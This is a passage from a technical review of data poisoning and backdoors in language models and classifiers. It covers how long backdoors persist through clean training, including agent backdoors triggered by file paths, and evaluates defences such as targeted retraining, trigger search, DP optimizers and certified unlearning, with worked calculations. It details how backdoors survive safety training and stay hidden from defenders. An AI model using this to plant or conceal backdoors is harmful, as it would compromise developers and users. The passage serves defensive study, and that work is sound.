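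Three of the four planted behaviours remained measurable after continued training on clean data. Poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, repeated confidential prompts on command, and favoured the attacker's choice when comparing products or facts. This last behaviour required no trigger. The gibberish behaviour survived even when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned.

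The fourth behaviour was compliance with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent difference in safety between poisoned and unpoisoned models after post-training. One possible reason is that the post-training data contained harmful requests with safe answers, which directly contradicted the planted behaviour. The data had no examples that dealt with gibberish, and the trigger still often made the model's answers incoherent. The models may also have been too weak to learn the intended behaviour properly, so this result is only modest evidence that safety training removes such backdoors.

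*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found high persistence through a longer sequence of clean training. It tested agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The poisoning taught them to run a harmful command when a request contained a certain kind of file path. Clean post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded the agent for solving command-line tasks.

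In the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO, so the two further stages of clean training had practically no effect on this rate. The attack counted as successful on a prompt if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. An agent that ran it in only 8% of attempts on every prompt would also reach about 93%, so these figures don't mean that the agent nearly always misbehaved. With a different trigger, a rare string of characters, the rate was only 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.5% after GRPO.

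The attack success rate was low before post-training because the model had not yet learned the agent's conversation format. The backdoor appeared after clean supervised fine-tuning taught the model that format. A developer who tested the pretrained model in that format could therefore conclude that it was safe, even though the planted behaviour was already in the weights.

### How long clean training takes

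Souly and colleagues measured how quickly a backdoor fades when pretraining continues on clean text. The backdoor made the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack success rate fell only slowly over at least 1,700 further steps on clean data, or about 3.6 billion tokens at 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch.

How quickly a backdoor faded depended on how the poison had been distributed during training. Souly and colleagues tried three mixtures of clean and poisoned data, all of which initially produced an attack success rate near 100%. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The initial rate of fading is therefore a poor guide to how much clean training is needed to remove a backdoor.

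In another test, they inserted five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining and finished the original schedule on clean data. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. In this pattern, each doubling of the training lowers the rate by about the same amount, so further reductions take more and more steps. The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the behaviour too, but this soon became rare. A defender would then be less likely to discover the backdoor by accident.

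Clean fine-tuning worked better on a backdoor introduced during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned examples, then on clean ones. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports less complete removal in a 7-billion-parameter agent. Additional supervised fine-tuning on clean data lowered the remaining attack success rate, but training for longer on the same data did not eliminate the backdoor. The longer training added 3,100 updates of eight examples each, or about 25,000 examples. This is a quarter of the number in the Llama experiment, so more data might have lowered the rate further. By the reasoning in the two-weight example, repeating data that never activate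 the backdoor is unlikely to help much.

### The learning rate

The learning rate can decide the outcome even when the amount of training stays the same. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) compares nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay on a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words. Each run made 25 passes through a clean set. It reports attack success rates on 100 test inputs.

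| Learning rate | No weight decay | Decay strength 0.01 | Decay strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.00003 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 33% | 69% | 0% |

Clean accuracy was 99% or 100% in all nine runs, so a defender who picked one of the two lower learning rates could not have told from it that the backdoor was intact. The highest rate removed much or all of the backdoor with almost no visible loss of clean accuracy, which suggests raising the learning rate until clean accuracy begins to fall.

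The role of weight decay is less clear. Strong decay removed the backdoor completely, but weak decay left more of it than no decay. Each entry appears to be a single run, so chance could explain part of this pattern. Decay alone also shrinks weights very slowly at these settings. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay strength of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient takes about 69,000 steps to halve. Unless the runs were very long, most of the removal probably came from clean gradients that reached the backdoor's weights.

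A stronger repair can damage abilities that the clean set doesn't exercise. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 clean examples and tested it on 100 questions from each of several benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, its score fell from 95% to 50%, partly because the training data contained no multiple-choice questions and the model no longer reliably answered with a letter. The model also refused 29% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 6%. The defender needs to test the repaired model on more than the task in the clean set.

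### Clean data that contradict the planted behaviour

A small number of well-chosen examples can achieve more than a large amount of general clean data. Souly and colleagues tested this on a GPT-3.5-turbo model that had been fine-tuned to answer in German when a trigger was present. They trained it further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples, even without the trigger in them, reduced the attack success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, whose backdoor came from pretraining data, 2,000 such examples reduced the rate almost to zero.

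Training examples that contradict the planted behaviour change weights that general clean data don't affect. To choose them, the defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need a good guess about what the attacker wanted. Safety training is a natural candidate for backdoors that unlock harmful answers, since it teaches the model to refuse. The method may also suppress the behaviour too broadly. For example, a model that has learned to answer German questions in English is less useful to German speakers.

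Another approach is to search for the trigger and then train against it. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoors in pretrained language models as persisting through later fine-tuning. Its defence requires only the model's weights and a small set of clean text, and looks for words that have an unusual effect on the model's internal representations. In a backdoored BERT model, different texts with the same trigger had almost identical representations, with a similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction). The similarity between texts with and without the trigger was 0.08, compared with 0.97 in a clean model.

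Once the search has found likely triggers, the defender can train the model to respond normally to texts that contain them. Zhao and colleagues report that, in tests on 15 models, they detected at least 98.3% of backdoors and reduced attack success to the level of clean models. But the search is for triggers made of particular words, so a backdoor triggered by a writing style or a topic would be harder to find this way.

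### Model size and the time of planting

Larger models may be harder to repair. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the attack success rate after all post-training was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion. All three had trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison. They suggest that larger models retain rare associations better through later training. *Sleeper Agents* also found greater persistence in larger models, but Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only when the poisoned behaviour was repeating the prompt. Four billion parameters is small by current standards, so the trend might continue or level off in the largest models.

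The stage at which the attacker planted the behaviour may matter too. The backdoor that was almost completely removed from Llama had been planted during fine-tuning, while the most persistent one in Hu and colleagues' experiments had been planted during pretraining. Souly and colleagues suggest that a backdoor from fine-tuning could be easier to remove, at least in GPT-3.5-turbo, because the fine-tuning service probably adjusts only a small number of weights, which would confine the backdoor to them. But the experiments also differed in the planted behaviour, the amount of poison and the clean data, and training on examples that contradicted Pythia's pretraining backdoor was effective against it. Whether the clean data bear on the planted behaviour is therefore a better guide for the defender than when the behaviour was planted.

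## Continued training on suspect data with a DP optimizer

A developer who trains a clean model further on suspect data needs to keep poisoned examples from corrupting it. A DP optimizer is suitable because it limits the effect of each new example on the model, so the developer doesn't need to know which examples are poisoned or what the attacker wants.

### Gradient shaping

Hong and colleagues looked for a property shared by different kinds of poisoning. They trained classifiers on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with two kinds of poisoned examples added. For the first kind, they overlaid a coat on a picture of a dress and kept the label "dress", which contradicts what the model learns from clean pictures. For the second, they put a white square in the corner of various pictures and labelled them all "coat", as in a backdoor attack. They compared the gradients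 of clean and poisoned examples throughout training.

The poison gradients were larger on average than the clean ones. The gap was wider when the model had already learned from clean data, because its clean gradients were then small. Gradients from the overlaid pictures also pointed partly against the clean ones, more so as the coat became more visible. With the white square, the poison gradients were large at first but shrank as the model learned to associate the square with coats. A defence therefore has to work before the model learns this association.

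Hong and colleagues use the term gradient shaping for any method that reduces the differences in length and direction between poison and clean gradients during training. They tested the idea with DP-SGD. Clipping reduces the difference in length, and the noise makes the updates point less consistently in the attacker's direction. In one of their comparisons, the poison gradient was on average 7.46 times as long as the clean ones under ordinary training and 1.14 times as long under DP-SGD. The attack on that target succeeded under ordinary training and failed under DP-SGD.

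### A batch with one poison and a batch with ten

Suppose a batch of 100 examples contains one poison with a gradient of length 30 and 99 clean examples with gradients of length 1. The poison contributes 30 of the gradients' combined length of 129, or 23%. A clipping norm of 4 shortens the poison's gradient to 4 and leaves the others unchanged, so the poison's share falls to 4 of 103, or about 4%.

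Suppose the batch contains ten such poisons and 90 clean examples. The poisons supply 77% of the total gradient length before clipping and 31% afterwards, so an attacker can make up for clipping by planting more examples.

Lowering the clipping norm to 1 would reduce the ten poisons' share of the total gradient length to 10%, which is their share of the batch. Clipping can't reduce it further, because below a norm of 1 the optimizer clips the clean gradients too.

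The share of total length can also understate the poison's influence. If the 90 clean gradients pointed in unrelated directions, they would largely cancel out, and their sum would be only about 9.5 long. The gradients from ten copies of the same poison all point in the same direction, so even after clipping at 4, their sum would be 40 long.

### The re-training experiment

The best-known result in the paper comes from Purchase-100, a dataset of customers' purchases sorted into 100 shopping styles. Hong and colleagues trained a logistic regression model, which has a single layer of weights, on 10,000 clean records. They then retrained it on the same records plus poison made with Shafahi and colleagues' clean-label method.

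The attacker in this experiment knew the model's weights. For each target, the attacker could try 100 records as the starting point for a poison. A one-poison attack counted as a success if any of these attempts made the model misclassify the target at any point during re-training, provided general accuracy hardly fell. The DP optimizer was a private version of Adam with a clipping norm of 4.0 and a noise multiplier of 0.01.

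| Optimizer for the clean base model | Optimizer for re-training on poison | Success with one poison | Success with several poisons | Average number of poisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.58% (34 of 73 targets) | 100% | 1.79 |
| Ordinary | DP | 17.81% (13 of 73) | 61.64% | 2.47 |
| DP | Ordinary | 16.67% (13 of 78) | 100% | 3.47 |

Re-training with the DP optimizer reduced the number of successful one-poison attacks by about 60%. It helped much less against an attacker who could plant several poisons. That attacker still succeeded against most targets, and successful attacks needed, on average, less than one additional poison.

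Using the DP optimizer earlier, on clean data, and then re-training with ordinary Adam gave some benefit (last row of the table). To explain this, Hong and colleagues studied a small two-dimensional example, where a model trained with DP-SGD was more confident about inputs near its decision boundary. They suggest that a poison then has to change the weights more to move a target across the boundary. The DP guarantee does not cover the poison here, because the ordinary optimizer processed it.

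Using the DP optimizer in both stages may protect better. The paper reports a success rate of 8.97% for one poison in another set of runs with the same clipping and noise settings. These runs probably used the DP optimizer in both stages, because 8.97% is 7 of 78 and the DP-trained base model had 78 targets.

### Why the experiment shows prevention and not removal

The base model was clean and the poison was introduced only during re-training, so the fall from 46.58% to 17.81% measures how much poisoning was prevented. It is not evidence that re-training with a DP optimizer removes poison a model has already learned.

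Hong and colleagues did not test removal. To do so, they would have had to start from weights that already misclassify the targets, continue training on clean data with and without the DP optimizer, and count how many targets the model still misclassified. Pawelczyk and colleagues later tried noisy continued training on models that were already poisoned, and it did not reliably remove the poison.

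The DP guarantee can't establish whether continued training removes a backdoor either, because it only limits the effect of changes to the new data, comparing training runs that start from the same weights. Suppose those weights contain a backdoor, and let S in the definition of differential privacy be the set of models in which the backdoor still works. If the backdoor always survives training on either of two neighbouring datasets, both probabilities are 1 and the inequality holds, even with ε = 0.

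Strong privacy can hinder a repair. If ε and δ were both 0, the outcome of training could not depend on the new data, so clean examples could not stop the model from responding to the trigger.

### Images, larger attacks and the cost in accuracy

Hong and colleagues report how much the defence reduces accuracy as relative accuracy loss, which is the drop in accuracy as a share of the undefended clean model's accuracy. A relative loss of 15% would take a model from 80% accuracy to 68%.

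On FashionMNIST, a clipping norm of 1.0 reduced the one-poison success rate to 1.33%, with a 4% relative loss of accuracy. A norm of 2.0 and a noise multiplier of 0.8 reduced the success rate to zero, with a relative accuracy loss below 10%. The results were worse on CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs are harder to classify. Clipping at 0.1 lowered the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. A configuration with a noise multiplier of 0.4 gave almost the same protection with a 15% loss.

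More extensive tests on Purchase-100 confirmed that clipping is weak against several poisons. Lowering the clipping norm from 8.0 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisons the attacker needed from 1.08 to 5.43, but the attack still almost always succeeded. Lowering the norm further did not help, as expected from the batch arithmetic.

Noise defended against these larger attacks but greatly reduced the model's accuracy. With a clipping norm of 4.0 and a noise multiplier of 0.4, the attack success rate fell to 7.14% and the attacker needed 27.5 poisons, but the relative accuracy loss was 74.8%. For a network with a hidden layer, a noise multiplier of 1.0 stopped every attack, with a relative accuracy loss of 61.2%. Hong and colleagues attribute these losses to the constant size of the noise. Gradients shrink as a model learns, so noise that was tolerable at the start later outweighs the useful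 signal. They suggest scaling the noise to the recent average gradient length, which would give up the privacy guarantee.

The same study also tested indiscriminate poisoning, this time on models trained from scratch on pictures of coats and dresses. When the attacker added poison equal to 40% of the clean data, with labels flipped at random, clipping gradients to a norm of 4.0 reduced the relative accuracy loss from 2.8% to 1.1%. Adding noise gave no further benefit. Clipping failed against a stronger attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, and a norm of 2.0 increased the loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. That attack consisted of thousands of copies of three images, so the poison gradients reinforced one another. A simple search for duplicates would probably have caught it.

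### A bound for several poisons

The definition of differential privacy covers a change of one example, but applying it repeatedly gives a bound for any number of poisons. Let p₀ be the probability that training on clean data happens to produce the result the attacker wants, and let pₖ be the probability after the attacker has planted k examples. If δ is 0, each additional poison multiplies the probability by at most e^ε:

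p₁ ≤ e^ε × p₀

p₂ ≤ e^ε × p₁ ≤ e^(2ε) × p₀

and, after k steps,

pₖ ≤ e^(kε) × p₀

This is the group-privacy bound. If δ is greater than 0, each step adds another δ, which every later step multiplies by e^ε. *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (Oprea and Jagielski, 2021) gives the total as δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

Suppose the attacker's result would occur by chance in 1% of clean training runs. Ignoring δ, the bound limits the attacker's probability of success as follows.

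| Number of poisons | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% | no useful limit |
| 3 | 1.3% | 20% | no useful limit |
| 5 | 1.6% | no useful limit | no useful limit |
| 25 | 12% | no useful limit | no useful limit |

For five poisons at ε = 1, the formula gives an upper bound of 148%, which rules out nothing. The bound is useful only when k is less than ln(1/p₀) / ε. At ε = 1, that means at most four poisons if p₀ is 1%, and only nine if p₀ is 0.01%.

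The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents are far outside this range. With p₀ at 1%, a developer would need an ε below about 0.018 per document for the bound to be informative. Since about the same number of documents worked at every model size, the required ε would be about the same for large and small models.

### Why the settings in the re-training experiment give no useful bound

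Hong and colleagues did not calculate ε, because they wanted settings that resisted poison with little loss of accuracy, regardless of privacy. With a noise multiplier of 0.01, the privacy guarantee is practically meaningless. One poisoned example can shift the sum of the clipped gradients by the full clipping norm C, while the noise in any direction has a standard deviation of only 0.01 × C, so the sums with and without that example can be 100 standard deviations apart.

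For Gaussian noise, a gap of that size typically makes the observed sum about e^5000 times more likely with the poison than without it, since 100² / 2 = 5,000. That is for a single training step, and re-training takes many. In the runs that clipped without noise, ε had no finite value.

The protection in these experiments is therefore an empirical result for particular attacks and datasets. An attacker who designed poison to survive clipping might do better. Settings with much more noise came closer to a meaningful guarantee, but on Purchase-100 the model lost most of its accuracy.

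### Theory and attacks on private models

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extended the group-privacy argument to attackers with other goals. They describe the attacker's goal by a cost that falls as the model gets closer to what the attacker wants. For a cost that is never negative, and with δ = 0, they prove that

average cost after poisoning ≥ e^(−kε) × average cost on clean data

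The cost is averaged over the random noise in training. By the theorem, an attacker must change at least ln(τ) / ε training examples to divide this cost by τ. Cutting it to a tenth takes at least 24 examples at ε = 0.1 and at least 3 at ε = 1. If δ is greater than 0, the theorem no longer rules out a cost of zero once the attacker can change enough examples.

Ma and colleagues attacked small private logistic and ridge regression models. These models had noise in the training objective or the finished weights, so the experiments did not test DP-SGD. On a dataset of 317 points, the attacker tried to push the model towards particular weights. The attacker's loss, which is lower when the model is closer to those weights, was 3.43 when the attacker could change ten points and 1.20 when the attacker could change all of them. On a dataset of 1,598 wines, with ε = 1, changing 100 records pushed the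 model towards a high rating for one of the worst wines.

The attacks worked better with more poisons and with weaker privacy, as the theory predicts, but they did not achieve as much as the bound allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may be too pessimistic because it ignores how the particular model learns. They also suggest that their attacks may not have been the best possible ones, so a defender can't safely assume that the bound is too pessimistic.

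### Whether clipping or noise provides the protection

Oprea and Jagielski object that the theorem of Ma and colleagues compares private models trained on poisoned and clean data, while a defender needs to know whether a private model does better than an ordinary one. They tested this with logistic regression on handwritten 3s and 5s, using a private method that adds noise to the training objective and does not clip gradients. The attacker planted five copies of the target with the wrong label.

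The vulnerability score is 0 if the loss on the target matches that of an ordinary model trained on clean data, and 1 if it matches that of an ordinary model trained on the poison. The median score for the private models worsened with stronger privacy, from 9.23 at ε = 2 to 16.52 at ε = 1 and 27.28 at ε = 0.5. The score includes all the loss on the target, whether poison or noise caused it, and a wrong answer harms the defender either way. The inputs that were easiest to poison were also the ones that noise damaged most.

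Clipping without noise did better, with a median score of 0.24 at a clipping norm of 0.2. Accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 95.7% without clipping. But the defence beat ordinary training in only 60% of cases, and a norm of 0.05 raised the median score to 5.67. Oprea and Jagielski conclude that DP-SGD probably succeeds against poison because of clipping rather than differential privacy itself.

Experiments with neural networks for text don't fully support this conclusion. *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested clipping and noise separately and found that either could stop a backdoor.

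### Backdoors in text classifiers

Xu and colleagues placed the trigger phrase "differential privacy" at the start of poisoned texts. They planted 100 of these texts among 25,000 film reviews (IMDb), 500 among 560,000 encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) and 25 among 5,452 short questions (TREC). One of their models was BERT, which is pretrained on general text, so training it on the poisoned data is continued training.

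The table gives BERT's accuracy followed by the attack success rate, both in percent. Xu and colleagues subtract the errors the model makes without the trigger, so some success rates are slightly negative.

| Training method | IMDb | DBPedia | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.2 / 90.7 | 95.6 / 75.0 | 95.8 / 100.0 |
| Clipping at 0.0001, no noise | 87.4 / 50.1 | 99.3 / 99.4 | 96.4 / 100.0 |
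| Clipping at 0.00001, no noise | 84.8 / −0.9 | 99.2 / −0.2 | 95.4 / 100.0 |
| Noise multiplier 0.01 only | 86.4 / 4.3 | 99.1 / 0.0 | 96.2 / 100.0 |
| Noise multiplier 0.1 only | 84.1 / −1.6 | 98.9 / −0.2 | 87.2 / 80.2 |

On the film reviews and encyclopedia entries, both methods nearly eliminated the backdoor and lowered accuracy by no more than about four points. The noise was still far too small for a useful privacy guarantee. Oprea and Jagielski caution that private training may affect large neural networks differently from the simple models they studied.

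The defence was much weaker on TREC. In the best combined setting that Xu and colleagues report for BERT, the attack still succeeded 30.8% of the time, and accuracy fell to 87.4%. They suggest that the trigger had more influence because the questions were short, averaging 11 words. The dataset is also small, which generally makes it harder to average out the noise.

The right clipping norm would be hard for a defender to find. On DBPedia, reducing the norm from 0.0001 to 0.00001 lowered the attack success rate from 99.4% to practically zero, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could choose the larger norm and not notice that the attack still works.

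The attacker's trigger may be harder to suppress than a harmless backdoor planted as a test, so tightening the settings until the test backdoor disappears may not be enough. For a small convolutional network on DBPedia, clipping at 0.000001 reduced the attack success rate to 0.1% when the trigger was a fixed phrase, but the rate was still 76.8% when the attacker had used a trained model's gradients to choose the trigger words.

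Training with clipping at 0.000001 also took longer, averaging 28.7 passes through the data across the nine combinations of model and dataset, compared with 8.9 for ordinary training.

### A later test on images

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, designed clean-label poison that makes a classifier misidentify a particular car from many viewpoints. Altering 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images gave a success rate of 90.13%. Training with Hong and colleagues' method could stop the attack, but the model lost much of its accuracy.

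Simple changes to the images worked well against the same attack. Compressing the training images as JPEGs reduced the attack's success rate to 0.07%, but accuracy fell from 91.99% to 83.60%. Reducing the number of colour levels lowered the success rate to 2.48%, with an accuracy of 89.28%. Both methods disrupt the small pixel changes that this attack depends on, so they would probably do less against a visible patch. An attacker who expected them might also find a way around them.

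### Large language models and federated learning

Evidence on DP fine-tuning of large language models is still limited, and some of it concerns attacks other than ordinary data poisoning. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) studies malicious code, distributed with a model, that makes the model memorize secrets from a company's fine-tuning data. DP-SGD at ε = 4 reduced the attack's success rate from as much as 100% to zero. But when fine-tuning was meant to teach the model a new ability, DP-SGD also eliminated more than half of the improvement. The malicious code could also detect the DP optimizer and switch it off.

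*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) reports a less favourable result for an attack that makes a language model memorize sensitive training records the attacker has never seen. The attacker can tamper with the model directly or supply only poisoned data. The attack succeeded against DP training at noise levels that left the model usable. According to the paper, differential privacy limits how much each record changes the weights, but the attack exploits the shape of the loss around those weights, which differential privacy doesn't limit. The attack aims to extract private data, so the result doesn't show how well DP fine-tuning prevents an ordinary backdoor, but it does show that DP training doesn't protect against every kind of data poisoning.

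In federated learning, participants compute updates on their own data, so an attacker among them can skip the DP optimizer's clipping and noise. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) tested backdoors in this setting at ε = 1. Without any other defence, the attack success rate was close to 100% when the attacker skipped clipping and noise, and substantially lower when the attacker applied them. A developer who relies on a DP optimizer to keep poison out therefore has to ensure that every update from suspect data goes through it.

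## Noisy continued training with a proof of removal

Although a DP optimizer's guarantee does not cover poison already in the weights, clipping and noise can support a proof that the poison has been removed if the defender can list the poisoned examples. The defender continues training on the retain set, adding noise at every step, and calculates how closely the result matches a model that never trained on the forget set. This method, called certified unlearning, applies to situation (c).

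### What the proof promises

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, define the guarantee by comparing two models. The repaired model comes from training on all the data, including the forget set, and then running the noisy repair. The reference model comes from training on the retain set alone and then running the same repair. Nobody has to build the reference model, because only the proof uses it. A repair method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every forget set and every set S of possible outcomes,

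Pr[repaired model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference model ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with the two models exchanged.

Let S be the set of all models in which a given backdoor works. If the backdoor works in 1% of reference models, then at ε = 1 it works in at most about 2.7% of repaired models. At ε = 10, the 1% is multiplied by about 22,000 instead of 2.7, so the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

The inequality looks like the definition of differential privacy, but certified unlearning adds its noise after the original training, and that noise has to hide only the difference between two starting models, one trained with the forget set and one without. DP-SGD adds noise during the original training, before anyone knows which examples will cause trouble, so it has to hide the influence of every example.

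Certified unlearning treats the forget set as a whole, which matters most when there are many poisoned examples. With ε = 1, its bound for 250 poisoned documents is e¹, compared with e²⁵⁰ under DP training with ε = 1 per document. Koloskova and colleagues calculate that to give the same guarantee, DP-SGD would need a noise variance that grows at least with the square of the number of examples.

### Adding noise to the two-weight model

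The two-weight model from the discussion of ordinary fine-tuning shows what the noise does. The attacker set w₂ to 3, and clean data never produced a gradient for that weight. Suppose a model trained without the poison would have w₂ = 0, and the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each weight at every step.

Without weight decay, w₂ follows a random walk with mean 3. The variances of the steps add up, so its standard deviation after T steps is 0.05 × √T, or 1.58 after 1,000 steps. With the earlier decay settings, each step also multiplies w₂ by 0.999, so after 1,000 steps its mean is 1.10 and its standard deviation is 1.04.

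A model that started clean has the same standard deviation around a mean of 0. The guarantee therefore depends on the gap between the two means, measured in standard deviations. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the gap must be at most about 0.27 standard deviations.

| Steps | Decay strength | Mean of w₂ | Standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations | Backdoor works, poisoned start | Backdoor works, clean start |
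|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 3.00 | 1.58 | 1.9 | 90% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.1 | 54% | 17% |
| 50,000 | none | 3.00 | 11.18 | 0.27 | 57% | 46% |
| 2,300 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 1.11 | 0.27 | 27% | 19% |

The last two columns give the share of models that end up with w₂ larger than w₁ and therefore classify a fish with the trigger as a dog. Clean gradients keep w₁ close to 1 throughout.

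Noise alone makes the two starts hard to tell apart, but it doesn't correct the poisoned weight, whose mean is still 3 after 50,000 steps. The guarantee holds by then mainly because the noise has also damaged the models that started clean, nearly half of which now respond to the trigger. Adding weight decay pulls the poisoned weight back towards zero, so the same guarantee holds after 2,300 steps. The backdoor still works more often after a poisoned start (27%) than after a clean one (19%), a difference that ε = 1 allows.

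### Earlier proofs

The first proofs of this kind covered simple models. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) studied convex models, whose loss has a single valley, so training reaches nearly the same parameters from any starting point. Its method can handle an unlimited number of deletions without the error or the time per deletion growing.

In *Forget Unlearning*, Chourasia and Shah (2022) extended the approach to some non-convex losses with noisy gradient descent. They observed that the noise that protects the remaining records also rapidly erases what the model learned from deleted ones. For a model with d weights and n records, of which r change, they proved that the number of gradient computations saved over retraining is at least proportional to d × n × log(n/r).

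Their proof requires the loss to be bounded and smooth, where smooth means that a small change in the weights can't change the gradient abruptly. *Langevin Unlearning* (Chien and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis, also requires smoothness. According to Koloskova and colleagues, both analyses assume that the original training was already noisy. A developer who discovers poison after ordinary training can't meet that condition. Koloskova and colleagues also say that the defender needs to know how smooth the loss is to choose the noise level. That smoothness is hard to calculate for a modern network.

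### The procedure for neural networks

Koloskova and colleagues removed these conditions with a proof that holds for any loss function and for a model trained with any optimizer. The main version of their method is gradient clipping.

1. The defender shrinks the trained model's whole weight vector to length C₀ if it is longer. Two starting models can then be at most 2C₀ apart.
2. The defender draws a batch from the retain set, computes its gradient and clips it to length C₁.
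3. The defender takes a step with learning rate η and weight decay strength λ, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every weight:

   new weights = old weights − η × (clipped gradient + λ × old weights) + noise

4. The defender repeats steps 2 and 3 for T noisy steps, as many as the target ε and δ require.
5. The defender stops clipping and adding noise, and fine-tunes the model on the retain set in the ordinary way to recover accuracy.

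Step 2 clips the gradient of the whole batch, whereas DP-SGD clips each example's gradient separately. Per-example clipping is unnecessary here because the batch contains no forget-set examples whose influence must be limited. Clipping the batch gradient limits how far the two models drift apart, since two clipped gradients can push them at most 2ηC₁ further apart in one step. The last stage can't weaken the guarantee, because it uses only the retain set and would change the reference model in the same way.

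The other version, model clipping, clips the entire weight vector instead of the gradient. After each update, it shrinks the vector to length C₂ and then adds the noise. Clipping brings the two models within 2C₂ of each other, however far apart they were, and each further noisy step multiplies δ by a fixed factor below 1.

### How much noise the theorems require

For gradient clipping without weight decay, Koloskova and colleagues prove (ε, δ)-unlearning if

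s² = 9 × ln(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁ηT)² / (ε² × T)

provided that ε is below 3 × ln(1/δ), which is about 35 for δ = 10⁻⁵. More steps spread the noise more thinly but give the gradients more time to push the models apart. The noise per step is smallest at T = C₀ / (ηC₁).

With C₀ = 1, C₁ = 1, η = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best number of steps is 100, and the noise added at each step has a standard deviation s of about 2.04. Adding all the noise in a single step, which Koloskova and colleagues call output perturbation, would require a standard deviation of 9.69. The noise per step is much smaller, but over 100 steps it adds up to a standard deviation of about 20. Spreading the noise over many steps helps only if the gradients can repair some of the damage between additions, and with these settings each gradient moves the weight vector by at most 0.01.

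With weight decay, the requirement becomes

s² = 72 × ηλ × ln(1/δ) × (C₀ × (1 − ηλ)^T + C₁/λ)² / ε²

The contribution of the starting weights, C₀, now shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. But the theorem holds only if ηλ is between ½ and 1, so every step at least halves the old weights. The poisoned weight in the small example would fall from 3 to 0.75 or less in two steps. The useful weights shrink just as fast, and clipped gradients can restore only a little of what is lost. Koloskova and colleagues also give a more complicated formula that allows weaker decay, which they used in their experiments.

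For model clipping with ε below 1, the required noise per step falls towards 1.34 × C₂ / ε as the number of steps grows. With δ = 10⁻⁵, about 12 steps reduce it to 1.9 × C₂ / ε. This is a fifth of the noise required for output perturbation if C₂ equals C₀, but the defender has to add it at every step.

### Accuracy and computation compared with retraining

The main experiments used very small networks, with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. The forget set was a random 10% of the training images, and the target was ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The table shows how many passes through the CIFAR-10 data each method needed to reach a given accuracy.

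| Accuracy | Training from scratch | Output perturbation | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The saving shrinks as the required accuracy rises, from half the computation at 30% accuracy to about a fifth at 50%. Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed a budget of 10% of the original training, which here would be ten of the 100 passes, enough to reach only 40% accuracy.

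The noisy phase lasted fewer than 100 steps, but in one CIFAR-10 run it reduced accuracy to almost zero. Ordinary fine-tuning then overtook training from scratch within about one pass through the data. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that the model had kept useful information from its original training.

The settings of that run make this doubtful. The run used C₀ = 20 and decay that halves the weights at every step, and the appendix lists 11 noisy steps for the same settings. After 11 halvings, what remains of the original weight vector has a length of at most 0.01, while the noise from a single step has a length of about 36. The faster recovery may have another cause, such as the scale of the new starting weights.

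The listed noise levels also appear too low for the stated guarantee. In one MNIST setting, with a single noisy step, C₀ = 0.01, C₁ = 100 and η = 0.0001, two models can end up 0.04 apart. Hiding that difference at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.15, but the listed value is 0.028, which gives an ε of about 6.6 at the same δ. A tighter proof can't explain the discrepancy, because 0.15 is already the least noise that suffices in the worst case for a single step. The reported accuracy is therefore probably too high for ε = 1. Errors like this are why certified methods still need independent auditing.

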